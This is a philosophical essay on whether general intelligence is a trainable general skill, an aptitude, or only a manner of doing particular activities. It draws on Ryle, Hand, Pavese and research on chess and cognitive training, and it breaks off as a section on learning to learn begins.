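# Is general intelligence a trainable skill, or does it show only in particular activities?

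## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the quality people attribute to someone who does well at many different kinds of intellectual task and seems likely to do well at new kinds. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all use the notion, but they disagree about whether the quality exists apart from the particular things a person or machine does well, and about whether training can produce more of it. There is a much older, similar dispute about practical wisdom, or good judgement about how to act and live. People speak of wisdom as one quality too, but they only ever see particular good and bad decisions.

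Nora, a hypothetical tournament chess player, has an Elo rating of 2,100, based on her results in tournament games. Players rated above 2,000 typically count as experts, according to Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*. Nora's friends say that she is a strong chess player and that she is intelligent. Her rating shows that she is a strong player, but it is less clear what calling her intelligent adds, or what would show it to be true.

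In *The concept of intelligence*, a paper in the philosophy of education, Hand (2007) examines the phrase "an intelligent footballer". His analysis also applies to "an intelligent chess player". If Nora's friends call her that, they may mean that she plays chess and is also intelligent, in which case her intelligence has no more to do with chess than her hair would if they called her "a red-haired chess player". Or they may mean that she plays intelligently, as someone else might play aggressively, and that a general quality of her mind shows in her moves. Hand denies that the phrase can simply mean that she plays well, which is close to how Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher he is criticising, understood such phrases.

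The relevant evidence depends on which of these Nora's friends mean. If "intelligent" only means "good at chess", her tournament results are all the evidence there could be. If it describes Nora more generally, the results are at most a clue, and her friends would learn more by watching her deal with a tax form, a new language or a quarrel between neighbours.

Burgoyne and colleagues pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of .24 between chess skill and four broad abilities (reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, which here is about 6%. For reasoning about new problems, the correlation was .32 among young players and .11 among adults. But the adults all had rankings and most of the young players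 did not, so the difference could be due to age, skill or both. The ranked players' ratings were also fairly close together, which tends to lower any correlation.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score, on average, about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than people who don't play, which would be seven or eight points on an ordinary IQ scale. So knowing that Nora plays chess makes a high test score somewhat more likely. Her friends can probably learn very little more from knowing that her rating is 2,100 rather than 1,900. This assumes that the tests measure intelligence, which is one of the things in dispute.

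### General or specific, trainable or not

Suppose one of the friends says, "Of course she's intelligent. Chess has trained her mind." The remark combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that intelligence is general, so whatever intelligence Nora has at the chessboard she also has away from it, and the second is that training can raise it.

A capacity is general if it helps with tasks that have little else in common, and specific if it helps only with one activity and closely related ones. Generality is a matter of degree, and nobody has a good way to measure it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of a book about the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that an intelligence is more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. The page acknowledges that no mature formal theory supports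 this idea.

A capacity is trainable if practice or instruction raises it. This is narrower than saying that a person's surroundings affect it. Good food in childhood makes people taller, for example, but no exercise does. Hand points out that calling someone intelligent leaves open whether nature or upbringing made her so. It also leaves open whether lessons could make her more intelligent.

The two questions give four combinations, which familiar bodily capacities illustrate well enough.

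| | Training can raise it | Training cannot raise it |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Physical fitness: months of running also make it easier to swim and to climb stairs | Adult height: it helps with high shelves and with basketball, and no exercise adds to it |
| **Specific** | Playing the piano: lessons improve it and do nothing for one's cooking | The blink reflex: it protects the eyes, and practice does not make it better |

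If intelligence resembles fitness, the right sort of practice has made Nora better at things far removed from what she practised. If it resembles height, she was already as intelligent when she joined the chess club as she is now. If it resembles piano playing, she has learned to be intelligent at chess, and whether she is intelligent about money depends on what else she has learned. An inborn knack for one narrow thing might resemble the blink reflex, though few people would say that of human intelligence as a whole.

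People often argue from one row or column of this table to the other, and the argument usually fails. Sala and Gobet find little evidence that chess or music lessons make children smarter, and think it more likely that smarter people take up these pursuits and excel in them. A later review by Gobet and Sala, *Cognitive training*, finds that such training has no overall effect on loosely related tasks, although *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes the matter as still hotly debated. If there is no such effect, there may be no general intelligence, only chess ability, musical ability and so on, or intelligence may be general but untrainable, like height. Sala and Gobet themselves accept that general cognitive ability exists and predicts success at school and at work. Deciding whether intelligence is more like height or like playing the piano requires other evidence, such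 as the general factor, which statistically summarizes the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

A person can believe that intelligence is trainable without believing in a general thinking skill. In *Developing Intelligence*, Barrow denies that pupils can acquire such a skill by practice without regard to subject matter. He still argues that schools can develop intelligence by teaching pupils to understand and tell apart a few traditions of inquiry, including science and ethics.

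### Terms

A *performance* is what an agent does on a particular occasion, such as Nora's twentieth move last Tuesday or a child's answer to one question in a spelling test. Performances are all anyone observes, and a single one can mislead, since a beginner may play a brilliant move by luck.

A *skill* is an acquired ability, open to improvement, to do a particular kind of task on purpose. This account follows the philosopher Pavese's *Skill* (2026), which stresses that skill involves control. If Nora sees that castling would save her chess game but plays another move because she wants her nephew to win, she has lost none of her skill. Mere habit lacks this control, as when someone who has just moved house finds himself driving to his old address when he wants to go to the new one. Skill also comes in degrees, and Pavese distinguishes having a skill from counting as skilled, much as everyone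 has some height but only some people are tall. Nora may be a skilled player at her club and an ordinary one at an international tournament.

*Competence* is having reached a given level at an activity, however long that took. A driving examiner certifies competence, whether the candidate needed ten lessons or a hundred. *Aptitude* is the ease with which someone acquires competence. A child who makes quick progress on any instrument she picks up has an aptitude for music, which her teachers can often see well before she plays anything properly. The two often go together, but a slow learner may become fully competent and a quick one may give up after a month. Hand avoids the word "ability" because it can mean either one. A teacher who says that a pupil has "high ability" in mathematics could mean that she is already good at it or that it comes easily to her.

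A *general-purpose faculty* is a capacity, such as memory or attention, that nearly every task draws on and that develops without special training. Pavese does not count these faculties as skills, since every healthy person has them to some degree, but she thinks that people build skills by applying them to particular kinds of task. She is reluctant to call general intelligence a faculty for skills as such, because many capacities enter into it, it is not clear that they work as a unit, and the evidence for a dedicated seat in the brain is controversial. Even if intelligence is a bundle of capacities, people might still use it across many kinds of task.

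*Transfer* is improvement on one task caused by training on another. It is near when the tasks are alike, as when someone who has learned to drive one car can drive a different model. It is far when the tasks are unlike, as it would be if chess lessons raised a child's marks in mathematics. Sala and Gobet give a reason to expect little far transfer from chess. Expert play depends largely on familiarity with tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of the pieces, and that knowledge has no obvious use away from the board.

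Aristotle distinguished *practical wisdom* (*phronesis*), which is good judgement about how to act and live, from *techne*, the skill of a craft. A shoemaker uses her craft to get the best shoe out of the leather she has, but she needs practical wisdom to decide whether to close the shop for a year and look after her father. Barrow remarks that clever academics sometimes live rather unintelligently. He does not infer that theory and life need separate intelligences, because anyone who acts for reasons is already applying some theoretical understanding, and because people hesitate to call someone intelligent who plainly lacks intelligence in either.

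A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A pub quiz works the same way, with every team answering the same questions and being marked against the same answer sheet.

### Three views of intelligence

On the *activity view*, intelligence exists only as a way of doing particular activities, such as playing chess or arguing a case in court. If we call someone intelligent without having any activity in mind, we say nothing definite about her.

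On the *skill view*, general intelligence is itself an ability that practice can build. Someone who practised in the right way would think better about many subjects, including some she had never practised.

On the *aptitude view*, intelligence is ease or efficiency in learning new skills. Nora's rating is then a sign of intelligence only if we also know how easily she reached it.

These are families of views, and some definitions do not fit neatly into one. The psychologist Humphreys (1994) defines intelligence as the whole repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge that a person has acquired at a given time. This is close to the skill view, since learning enlarges the repertoire, but it treats intelligence as many skills, while the pure skill view treats it as one. Hand's own definition belongs to the aptitude family, since it makes intelligence an aptitude for activities that involve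 a great deal of theorizing, in a broad sense that covers planning and explaining as well as science. *General intelligence*, a reference entry on a website devoted largely to AI and reasoning, ascribes to most AI researchers a usage that more or less belongs to the same family. Beavers build dams by instinct, whereas human beings can learn to build dams and a great many other things for which they have no instinct, and the entry calls whatever makes this possible "general intelligence".

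The three views also don't match the table exactly. On the skill view, intelligence is general and trainable. On the activity view, it is specific and usually trainable. The aptitude view doesn't settle either question by itself, because an aptitude may be for music at large or only for the flute, and practice may or may not make someone a quicker learner.

Defenders of the activity view can say that intelligence exists only as "schematised" in activities, where to schematise a general notion is to give it definite content. Barrow's remarks about logic illustrate this. Contradiction is illogical in every subject, and a student can learn that rule quickly. But to recognise a contradiction in a mathematical theorem she has to understand the mathematics, and to recognise one in a moral argument she has to understand the morals. On the activity view, the word "intelligent" also gets its content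 from particular subjects. In chess it means such things as seeing a threat several moves ahead, in nursing it means such things as noticing that a patient has gone quiet, and the chess player and the nurse may share nothing beyond being called intelligent.

### One score, three conclusions

Giving people a test may not settle these philosophical questions. Suppose that Nora and her clubmate Tom both get forty right on a test of fifty pattern puzzles. Nora had never seen such puzzles before. Tom scored twenty-five on a similar test six months ago and has practised every evening since.

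On the activity view, the two are equally good at pattern puzzles, but this doesn't show how well either would run a business or cope with a bereavement. On the skill view, Tom may have made himself more intelligent in those six months, which could be tested by seeing whether he has also improved at problems quite unlike the puzzles. On the aptitude view, the equal scores are almost irrelevant, because what matters is how hard each had to work for them, and there the evidence favours Nora. Hand concludes from this that intelligence tests cannot measure intelligence, because a one-off test shows competence but not how easily the person acquired it. A teacher who has watched a pupil learn over a long period, on Hand's account, is in a good position to judge it.

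AI benchmarks raise the same difficulty, often in a worse form. If readers know that a system solved forty out of fifty puzzles but not what its developers trained it on, they cannot tell whether the system is in Nora's position or Tom's.

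## Ryle's argument that intelligence is a way of doing particular things

Most philosophers who hold the activity view took it from Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who thought his colleagues had inherited a very old mistake about the mind. Ryle (1945) described the mistake and argued against it in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, an address to the Aristotelian Society.

Ryle attacks the doctrine that intelligence is a special faculty, and that using it means considering propositions in one's head, mostly rules and maxims about how to do things. He calls anyone who believes this an intellectualist. On this view, practical activities such as cooking or fighting count as intelligent only because these inner acts accompany and guide them. A cook who makes a good omelette uses intelligence only in going over the rules for omelettes, not in carrying them out.

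Ryle thinks ordinary speech counts against equating the use of intelligence with thinking. If they were the same, "stupid thinking" would be a contradiction and "intelligent thinking" would be redundant, yet people often think stupidly.

### The regress

Ryle's main argument runs as follows:

1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considers, intelligently, a rule or maxim for doing it.
2. Considering a maxim is itself an act, which people can do intelligently or stupidly.
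3. So before she can consider the maxim intelligently, the agent must intelligently consider another maxim, and before that another, without end.
4. Nobody can get through an endless series of preparations.
5. So if the doctrine is true, nobody has ever done anything intelligently.
6. People do sometimes act intelligently.
7. So the doctrine is false.

He compares the situation to one in which nobody has any money and everyone hopes to borrow some.

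The same problem arises when the agent applies the maxim. Because a maxim is general, she has to see that it fits her particular situation and what following it would involve. She can do this well or badly too. If doing it well meant considering a further proposition about how to apply the maxim, she would then have to apply that proposition as well.

Ryle illustrates this with a stupid chess player. A clever opponent teaches him every rule and tactical maxim she can think of. He memorises them and can recite them on demand, but he may still play stupidly. Suppose one maxim is to put rooks on open files, the columns with no pawns on them, and another is to look after the queen. In his next game, he moves a rook to an open file when his queen is under threat, and he loses the queen. He knew both maxims but could not tell which one mattered on that move. A further maxim, such as "save the queen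 before you improve the rooks", would help him only if he could tell when to follow it, since giving up the queen sometimes wins the game.

The intellectualist may answer that the pupil knew the maxims only by rote, and would have made the right move if he had seriously considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replies that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if it came to him by luck, he might not see that it was the right one or how to use it. The intellectualist may also say that good players "implicitly" know many maxims that they have never put into words. But this doesn't explain why a player who knows the same maxims explicitly still plays badly.

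Ryle argues that even pure reasoning takes more than knowledge of truths. In a puzzle he takes from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and the same can happen with every further statement the teacher adds. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference.

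Jason Stanley, a recent critic, says that the regress argument refutes a straw man, since nobody believes that people recite a proposition to themselves before every intelligent act. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*, answers that the philosophers G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing, whose books Ryle owned, had defended a view very like this in print.

Kremer also reports a more serious objection, which Ian Gallie raised in 1948. Gallie pointed out that intellectualists might mean either of two things. They might mean that an act's being intelligent consists in its depending on an intelligent act of thought. The regress refutes that claim, though Gallie considered it too silly to need refuting. Or they might mean that practical acts are, as a matter of fact, intelligent only when they result from intelligent thought. This claim need not start a regress,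 because the thought itself may have come about in some other way. Jerry Fodor and Stanley later proposed that it comes about through automatic mechanisms, which are not themselves intelligent.

Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017) defend Ryle in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, replying that if an automatic mechanism selects the maxim and carries it out, we can no longer justifiably call the act intelligent or stupid. This conclusion seems hasty, because an intelligent act might come from processes none of which is intelligent, just as a choir can be loud although nobody in it sings loudly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* observes that much of cognitive science rests on the idea that intelligence involves hidden computations, and the regress does not refute every version of that idea. It does establish that some intelligent behaviour does not result from an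 earlier intelligent act of considering propositions, which is all Ryle needs for his next step.

### A manner of acting

If no hidden act makes a performance intelligent, something about the performance itself must make it so. Ryle says that to do something intelligently is "to do one thing in a certain manner". Similarly, someone who dances gracefully makes no movements in addition to her dancing, and a tidy room contains no extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy.

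The manner is harder to describe. Good results are not enough. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he reworked the address as a chapter, Ryle remarks that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. In the same passage, which Bäckström and Gustafsson quote in full, he adds that an intelligent agent applies standards as well as meeting them. She is ready to notice and correct her lapses, improve on her successes and learn from other people's example.

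This is also how Ryle separates skill from drilled habit. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. She has learned them properly when she can answer any multiplication question at once, and can work out how many toes there are in a room with six people. Similarly, a sergeant can drill recruits until they march and slope arms without thinking, but he has to teach them to shoot and read maps. In learning these skills, they become judges of their own performance. "Drill dispenses with intelligence, training enlarges it," Ryle writes. So on his account training can make people more intelligent, at least at whatever they are training to do.

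A single performance may not be enough to show whether someone acted intelligently. A clown's deliberate fall can look just like a clumsy man's accidental one. In *Intelligence Socialism*, Pavese quotes Ryle's test for whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or by skill. By this test, a skilled soldier can get on or near it again, even when the wind strengthens, the range changes and the target moves. Inferring an ability from a performance therefore requires varying the task.

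### From one manner to many intelligences

In a passage of *The Concept of Mind* that Hand quotes, Ryle says that a boxer, a surgeon, a poet and a salesman each apply the special standards of their own task. We call them clever, skilful, inspired or shrewd for how they box, operate, write or sell, not for what they think about advice on the subject. A boxer who deliberates like Hamlet may be a brilliant theorist of boxing, but he is an inferior fighter. Hand takes Ryle to mean that there are as many kinds of intelligence as spheres of activity, and Pavese reads him the same way. Hand reports that Ryle returned to the subject in a short 1974 paper, where he dwelt on the many species of intelligence and called "How intelligent is he?" an "over-generic" question that nobody can answer.

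This goes well beyond the regress. The reasoning has to be something like this. To act intelligently is to act in a certain manner. That manner depends on the activity, because a boxer's standards are no use to a surgeon. Therefore intelligence at boxing and intelligence at surgery are different qualities, and the same is true for every other activity.

Even if intelligence is a way of doing particular things, it doesn't follow that each activity has its own separate intelligence. Carefulness is also a way of doing things, and it takes different forms. A careful driver checks her mirrors and a careful proofreader checks the commas, but that doesn't show that they have different kinds of carefulness. Some people are careful about nearly everything. To find out whether carefulness is one trait or several, we would have to see whether careful drivers tend to be careful proofreaders, and why,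 rather than just think about manners of acting. And Ryle himself describes the intelligent manner, which includes correcting lapses and learning from examples, in the same way for all activities.

The regress argument doesn't support this step. It rules out only one conception of general intelligence, as a faculty that must consider propositions before any intelligent act. Suppose that Nora has a general knack for noticing what matters in an unfamiliar situation, and that it helps her with chess, tax forms and quarrels between neighbours. No regress begins as long as she uses the knack simply in how she plays, reads and listens, without a prior act of intelligent thought.

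Ryle could support this step with a better argument, although he does not spell it out. He claims at the end of the address that we can define words like "clever" and "shrewd" in terms of knowing how, and knowing how is always knowing how to do something. Intelligence would then always be intelligence at something. But that something can be very broad. Ryle's examples include reasoning and making discoveries as well as cooking omelettes and making jokes. He says a student of logic can learn to detect the same pattern in arguments about quite different matters. If reasoning is one activity, then intelligence at reasoning already extends to law, medicine and chess. Ryle gives no rule for counting activities, so "as many intelligences as activities" could mean thousands or only a handful.

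### Hand's three objections

Hand agrees with Ryle that clowns and chefs use their minds without stopping to theorise. But he objects to equating intelligence with competence, which he says Ryle and his followers do.

One of Hand's objections concerns the word "at". If someone tells us that Nora is competent, we can always ask what she is competent at, but asking what she is intelligent at sounds like a misunderstanding. The best reply comes from Christopher Winch, a follower of Ryle whom Hand quotes. Winch holds that "intelligent" is usually short for "intelligent at such-and-such", and points out that people have no difficulty with "He is an intelligent footballer". Hand answers that a mother who calls her daughter intelligent normally has no particular activity in mind.

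Hand reads phrases like "intelligent footballer" as naming either a separate fact about the player or a general quality that shows in his play, but these do not seem to be the only possible readings. On both, anyone who is an intelligent footballer is intelligent. Yet Pavese observes that people are reluctant to draw that conclusion, although they readily go from "She is a math genius" to "She is a genius". She has no survey to support this, and she treats the pattern as a sign of bias against physical skills. Still, if she is right about how people talk, many of them sometimes mean "intelligent at football", as Winch thought.

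A simpler reply is that people don't say someone is "athletic at" something either, and an athletic person may just be someone who runs, jumps and throws well, with no further quality behind these abilities. Hand is right that people speak of intelligence as belonging to the whole person, but the way they speak can't show that it is a single quality.

Hand also argues that competence is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. Someone may have become competent only after abnormally long and laborious instruction, and a child's first attempts at calculus may show extraordinary intelligence before she properly understands it.

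Ryle's account can accommodate the slow learner. His examples of the clock and the seal show that he never thought good results were enough for intelligence, and he was describing how people act, regardless of their progress at school. A surgeon might take twice as long as usual to qualify, yet when a patient bleeds unexpectedly, see the cause at once and change her plan. It would be odd to deny that she operated intelligently. Her slow training might make us hesitate to call her an intelligent person, but that is a different judgement.

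The child learning calculus is harder for Ryle to explain. He could say that she works on the problems in the right way, checking her steps and learning from her mistakes, even while her answers are wrong. But *The Concept of Mind* also says that people who know how to do something tend to do it well, and she doesn't yet. His followers could reply that she is already good at a different activity, picking up new mathematics. This fits the case, but being good at picking up new mathematics is an aptitude, and being good at picking up new subjects in general would be very close to what Hand means by intelligence.

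The remaining objection, from Hand, is that if intelligence were competence, then lack of competence would be stupidity, and Hand himself would be stupid merely because he had never learned chess. But Ryle's stupid chess player has learned all the maxims and can't use them. Ryle likewise says that a dull reasoner may know plenty of formulae and still argue badly. A page on intelligence from the University of the West Indies credits the philosopher John Kleinig with distinguishing the unintelligent from the merely non-intelligent. Someone who has never learned chess doesn't play it at all, so he doesn't play it unintelligently.

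This accounts for novices, but not for people who seem stupid in general. John White, another philosopher in Ryle's tradition, tried to meet such difficulties by separating three senses of "intelligence". The first is the inborn capacity to acquire abilities. The second is a particular learned ability, such as swimming or driving. The third is the successful use of such an ability on a given occasion, and stupidity is a failure to use it, perhaps through tiredness or panic. Hand objects that everyone has the inborn capacity, so White cannot use it to say that Dawn is intelligent and Tim is not. White also accepts that if stupidity is only ever a lapse, there are no stupid people, which Hand regards as absurd.

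A defender of Ryle can take a less extreme position than White and say that a stupid person is simply one who does a great many things stupidly. He then has to explain why the same person does so many different things stupidly, and one obvious explanation is that the person lacks something general.

### Which activities count

Ryle considered the boxer's skill intelligent, like the surgeon's, but not everyone would agree. *Intelligence elitism*, in Pavese's terminology, is the view that only theoretical or intellectual skills are intelligent, or, in a milder version, that they are more intelligent than practical, bodily skills such as carpentry and football. Theoretical skills, such as mathematics, aim at truth or knowledge. Intellectual skills, such as chess, can be exercised entirely in the head. *Intelligence socialism* is the view that all skilled behaviour is intelligent. A stronger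 version adds that theoretical skills like the mathematician's and practical skills like the carpenter's do not differ in principle in their intelligence. Pavese counts Ryle as a socialist and Hand as an elitist. She thinks the dispute matters for schools, because teachers would have a reason to prioritise theoretical subjects if those subjects were better at developing intelligence.

As Pavese points out, a socialist can believe that carpentry and mathematics both depend on the same general intelligence. So one can accept Ryle's generous list of intelligent activities without accepting that each has its own intelligence.

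Her main argument starts from a definition she finds in the work of many cognitive scientists and philosophers. Behaviour is intelligent if it has a goal, is flexible (it changes suitably when circumstances change), and is adaptive (it changes suitably with experience). She argues that all skilled behaviour meets these conditions and is therefore intelligent. A good tennis player, for example, is trying to win, adjusts her game from clay to grass, and learns from her last match.

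Some of the evidence is too weak for the argument. Pavese cites a 1959 study of factory workers who were still getting faster after rolling more than ten million cigars over seven years. But getting faster at the same task doesn't obviously show flexibility, and Pavese herself says that assembly-line repetition is at odds with intelligence. Ryle might have considered cigar rolling a drilled habit, like the circus seal's tricks.

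The definition is also easy to satisfy, as Pavese admits. A machine that looked up a stored response to every possible situation might satisfy it, and such a machine is arguably not intelligent. She therefore argues that the mental processes people associate with intelligence also occur in bodily skills. Her best example is the high jumper Dick Fosbury. In 1963 he could not clear the minimum height for high school competitions. He reasoned that he would be less likely to knock the bar off with his legs if he went over it backwards. He spent years refining the technique and won an Olympic medal with it in 1968.

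An elitist will say that Fosbury did his thinking between jumps. Pavese replies that no expert can prepare for every change of conditions or equipment, so experts must do some conscious thinking while they perform. This reply assumes that only conscious thought is flexible enough to handle such changes, which Ryle would have resisted. As Bäckström and Gustafsson report, he held that using one's wits in tennis and playing the game are a single activity, and that a player would have to stop playing to reflect.

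The elitist's best argument probably grants that carpenters and athletes think, and appeals instead to abstraction. Pavese concedes that theoretical and intellectual skills are likely to involve more abstract thinking than bodily ones, but denies that this makes them more intelligent. Abstraction simplifies a problem by leaving things out, and dealing with a concrete situation in all its detail can be harder, both for people and for programmers.

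That is a good answer to someone who admires abstract thinking because it is difficult, but the elitist may admire it because it is useful in so many places. Someone who understands why a long lever moves a heavy stone also understands something about crowbars, wheelbarrows and nutcrackers, while a carpenter's feel for oak may not help with steel. If intelligence is general, it is reasonable to expect it to apply this widely. Whether abstract skills do is a question of fact, and chess is a discouraging example, since it is as intellectual as any skill, yet Sala and Gobet found little far transfer from it.

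## Whether intelligence meets the conditions for being a skill

People who think that puzzles or schooling can make a child more intelligent in general often describe intelligence as a skill like any other, only broader. Whether it could be one depends on what a skill is. Pavese gives a detailed account of skill in the opening chapter of her book *The Practical Mind*, and general intelligence fails several of its conditions. Some of these failures follow from how she defines her terms, though, and provide little evidence about whether practice could raise intelligence.

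For Pavese, a skill is more than a reliable ability to bring something about. In one of her examples, Susie thinks that her smoking annoys John. He is actually annoyed by seeing her with something on her lips, so she succeeds whenever she tries. She has the ability to annoy him but no skill at it, because she succeeds in a way she doesn't know about.

Pavese's conditions for a skill appear below, with her view of whether general-purpose faculties meet them.

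| Condition | What it requires | Memory, attention and other general-purpose faculties |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | It is an ability to do some type of task, such as adding numbers | They show in tasks too, such as imagining something |
| Domain-specific | People tend to exercise it only in certain kinds of task | No: nearly every skilled action draws on them |
| Acquired | Whether someone develops it depends heavily on her surroundings | No: every healthy person develops them |
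| Open to improvement | Its owner can get better at it and, as an expert, find new ways of doing it | To some extent |
| Actively learned | Learning it takes thought about what one is doing and a search for mistakes | No |
| Under two-way control | Its owner can hold it back, or make mistakes on purpose | No |

### Testing general intelligence

If general intelligence is a skill, it should be a skill at some task. "Solving problems" and "thinking" are candidates, but they cover almost everything people do on purpose. Pavese sets no limit on how broad a type of task may be, so a defender of the skill view can say that intelligence is task-specific. This does little to show that intelligence is a skill, since remembering things is also a task, and memory would meet the same condition.

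General intelligence doesn't meet the condition that a skill must be domain-specific. A pianist uses her skill at the piano and in a few related tasks, whereas general intelligence, if it exists, is also useful for cooking and for arguing a case in court. But it fails this condition only because it is general, and someone who believes in general skills will object that the condition assumes there are none.

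Pavese considers the suggestion that we call the faculties "general skills". She replies that they differ from skills in other ways too. In their earliest forms, for example, they are hardly under control, as when babies coo and babble. So her case against a general skill depends on the other conditions.

Pavese's *The Epistemology of Skills* defines "acquired" using an idea from the philosophy of biology, that a trait is innate to the extent that it develops the same way in different surroundings. The biologist Konrad Lorenz observed that female mallards raised only among pintail ducks took no sexual interest in pintail drakes, but began courting as soon as they saw a male mallard. Sailing, by contrast, develops among people who live near water. According to Pavese, human beings cannot help developing reasoning, memory and attention to at least some degree, but they don't have to learn to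 sail.

The words "to at least some degree" matter here. Nearly every healthy child learns to run, but very few adults can run a marathon without training. Similarly, everyone may reason a little without being taught, while learning accounts for much of the difference between good reasoners and poor ones. Pavese admits that the boundary is sometimes unclear. Moving from place to place may be an instinct, for example, but people's walking postures vary between cultures. General intelligence could be a mixed case too, so it does not clearly fail this condition.

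General intelligence may well be improvable. Pavese accepts that practice can noticeably improve the general faculties, but experiments would have to show whether it improves general intelligence. She also holds that the same capacity can be a skill for someone who can improve it and not for someone who can't. Strangely, this means that if practice could raise Tom's general intelligence but not Nora's, only his would meet the condition that a skill can be improved, even if Nora were much more intelligent than he is.

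Pavese also expects experts to be able to innovate, and their successors to build on what they did. She contrasts this with zebra finches. In a colony started with birds raised in isolation, later generations gradually returned to the song of wild finches instead of enriching the one they inherited. People have handed down better ways of thinking, such as algebra and the controlled experiment, but these are methods for particular kinds of problem, and someone who learns algebra may only have become better at algebra.

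The condition of active learning separates skills from habits, which people can pick up through drill. Active learning in Pavese's sense doesn't require a teacher or a plan. Even learning from rewards can be active, because the learner chooses between actions and can choose differently when she no longer wants the reward. But a baby doesn't set out to acquire a memory and look for mistakes in how she is doing it. A ten-year-old who learns to check her own arguments comes much closer to active learning. So general intelligence doesn't meet the condition when it first develops, but it might later.

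The condition of control is the hardest to apply. Pavese illustrates a lack of control with apraxia, a disorder that often follows a stroke. A patient may be unable to make the sign of the cross when a doctor asks her to, yet make it easily on entering a church. Pavese says that the patient has kept the habit but lost the skill. An expert gymnast, by contrast, has so much control that she can show her pupils exactly how beginners misplace their shoulders.

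Nora can be unintelligent on purpose in much the same way. She can hand in a test full of wrong answers, and she will have to use her intelligence if she wants them to look like honest mistakes. But she can't decide not to notice that her nephew's excuse contradicts what he told her at breakfast. Noticing is more like understanding speech, which Pavese classes as a habit that enters into skills, because people can't help understanding sentences in a language they know.

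Judgement may be more controllable than this suggests. Pavese imagines a father who recognises that all the evidence should convict his son, but chooses to believe in his son's innocence. She suggests that the father weighs the evidence competently, even though he ends up with a belief it doesn't support. He would then resemble a chess player who sees the best move and plays another. However, the example assumes that people can choose what to believe, which many philosophers deny.

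### One faculty, many skills

Pavese takes talk of "reasoning skills" to refer to the many skills and habits that come from applying reasoning to different subjects. One is mathematical reasoning. Another is the philosopher's ability to think up counterexamples, which she describes as highly compartmentalised.

She compares this with breathing. Singers, divers and people who practise yoga all learn to control their breath, starting from the same instinct. That instinct can't have turned into any one of these skills, because it supports all of them and keeps working while the singer is asleep. Similarly, someone who learns to reason about mathematics still has the faculty they started with and can apply it to law. Pavese doubts that practising a general-purpose task without any particular subject would give anyone a general-purpose skill.

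The comparison shows how one faculty could support many skills, but not how broad those skills are. Children have to learn to read, they can improve at it, and they can stop whenever they like. Reading is specific to one kind of task, dealing with written words, yet it helps with history, cookery, chess and tax forms. Arithmetic is similar. A defender of the skill view could therefore give up the idea of a single skill of being intelligent and say that people become more intelligent by acquiring a few skills as widely useful as these. That position would be close to that of Humphreys, who thought of intelligence as a repertoire.

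Pavese bases her doubts about a single faculty for skills on a comparison with language. People who believe in a language faculty argue, among other things, that it is separable from other faculties. She sees no equally good case for treating general intelligence as a faculty, and prefers to describe it as a bundle of capacities.

Pavese elsewhere discusses a patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories of facts or events after surgery for epilepsy. But over ten trials he learned to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. So even learning, which might seem central to intelligence, involves more than one capacity, and a person can lose one while keeping another.

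Training can improve a bundle of abilities even if the bundle isn't a skill. Physical fitness, for example, depends on the heart, the lungs and many muscles. It isn't a skill by Pavese's conditions, because there is no particular task it is a skill at, but it is general and trainable. If general intelligence resembles fitness, the skill view is wrong to call it a skill but right that it can be trained and is useful across many activities, which is nearly everything that would matter to a teacher.

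Pavese would probably not object to this. She says she is making the word "skill" more precise for theoretical purposes, as chemists did with "acid". In the eighteenth century they recognised acids by signs such as a sour taste, and later they defined them as proton donors. She also allows that a broader notion of skill might be useful for other purposes. So her conditions give us a good reason not to classify general intelligence with piano playing, but we can't use them to determine whether practice increases it.

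### Does all intelligent behaviour come from skill?

Pavese also claims that anyone who identifies intelligent action with skilled action faces a regress. She thinks all skilled behaviour is intelligent, but some intelligent behaviour is not skilled. She points out that both can be true, because skilled behaviour is learned and some intelligent behaviour may not be.

The condition of active learning is enough to produce a regress of this kind, although Pavese's own version may run differently:

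1. People acquire every skill by active learning, which involves thinking about what they are doing and looking for mistakes.
2. Learning in this way is intelligent behaviour.
3. Suppose that all intelligent behaviour is the exercise of a skill.
4. Then anyone who acquires a skill must already have had another skill, which she used in learning it.
5. She must have acquired that skill by using a still earlier one, and so on without end.
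6. But everyone was born without any skills, so someone who now has skills must have had a first one.
7. So the supposition in step 3 is false, and some intelligent behaviour is not the exercise of a skill.

This regress goes back through the agent's life and has to stop in infancy or earlier, whereas Ryle's regress concerned what an agent must do before each intelligent act.

The second step is the weak point. Perhaps a baby's first attempts at learning are active without being intelligent. She waves her arms, sometimes hits a rattle, and does more of whatever made the noise. If she acquires her first crude skills this way and uses them to learn better ones, intelligence could appear gradually along with skill. To rule this out, we would need an account of intelligence on which the baby is already intelligent. Her learning seems to meet Pavese's behavioural definition to a small degree,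 but it is hard to say whether that is enough.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that practice cannot have produced all of anyone's intelligence. The skill view could still be largely right, because a person might start with a little intelligence that she never learned and build a great deal more through practice.

### Learning to learn

Another reply to the regress is that people can learn how to learn. The classic evidence is an experiment on monkeys, which the American psychologist Harry Harlow described in *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949).

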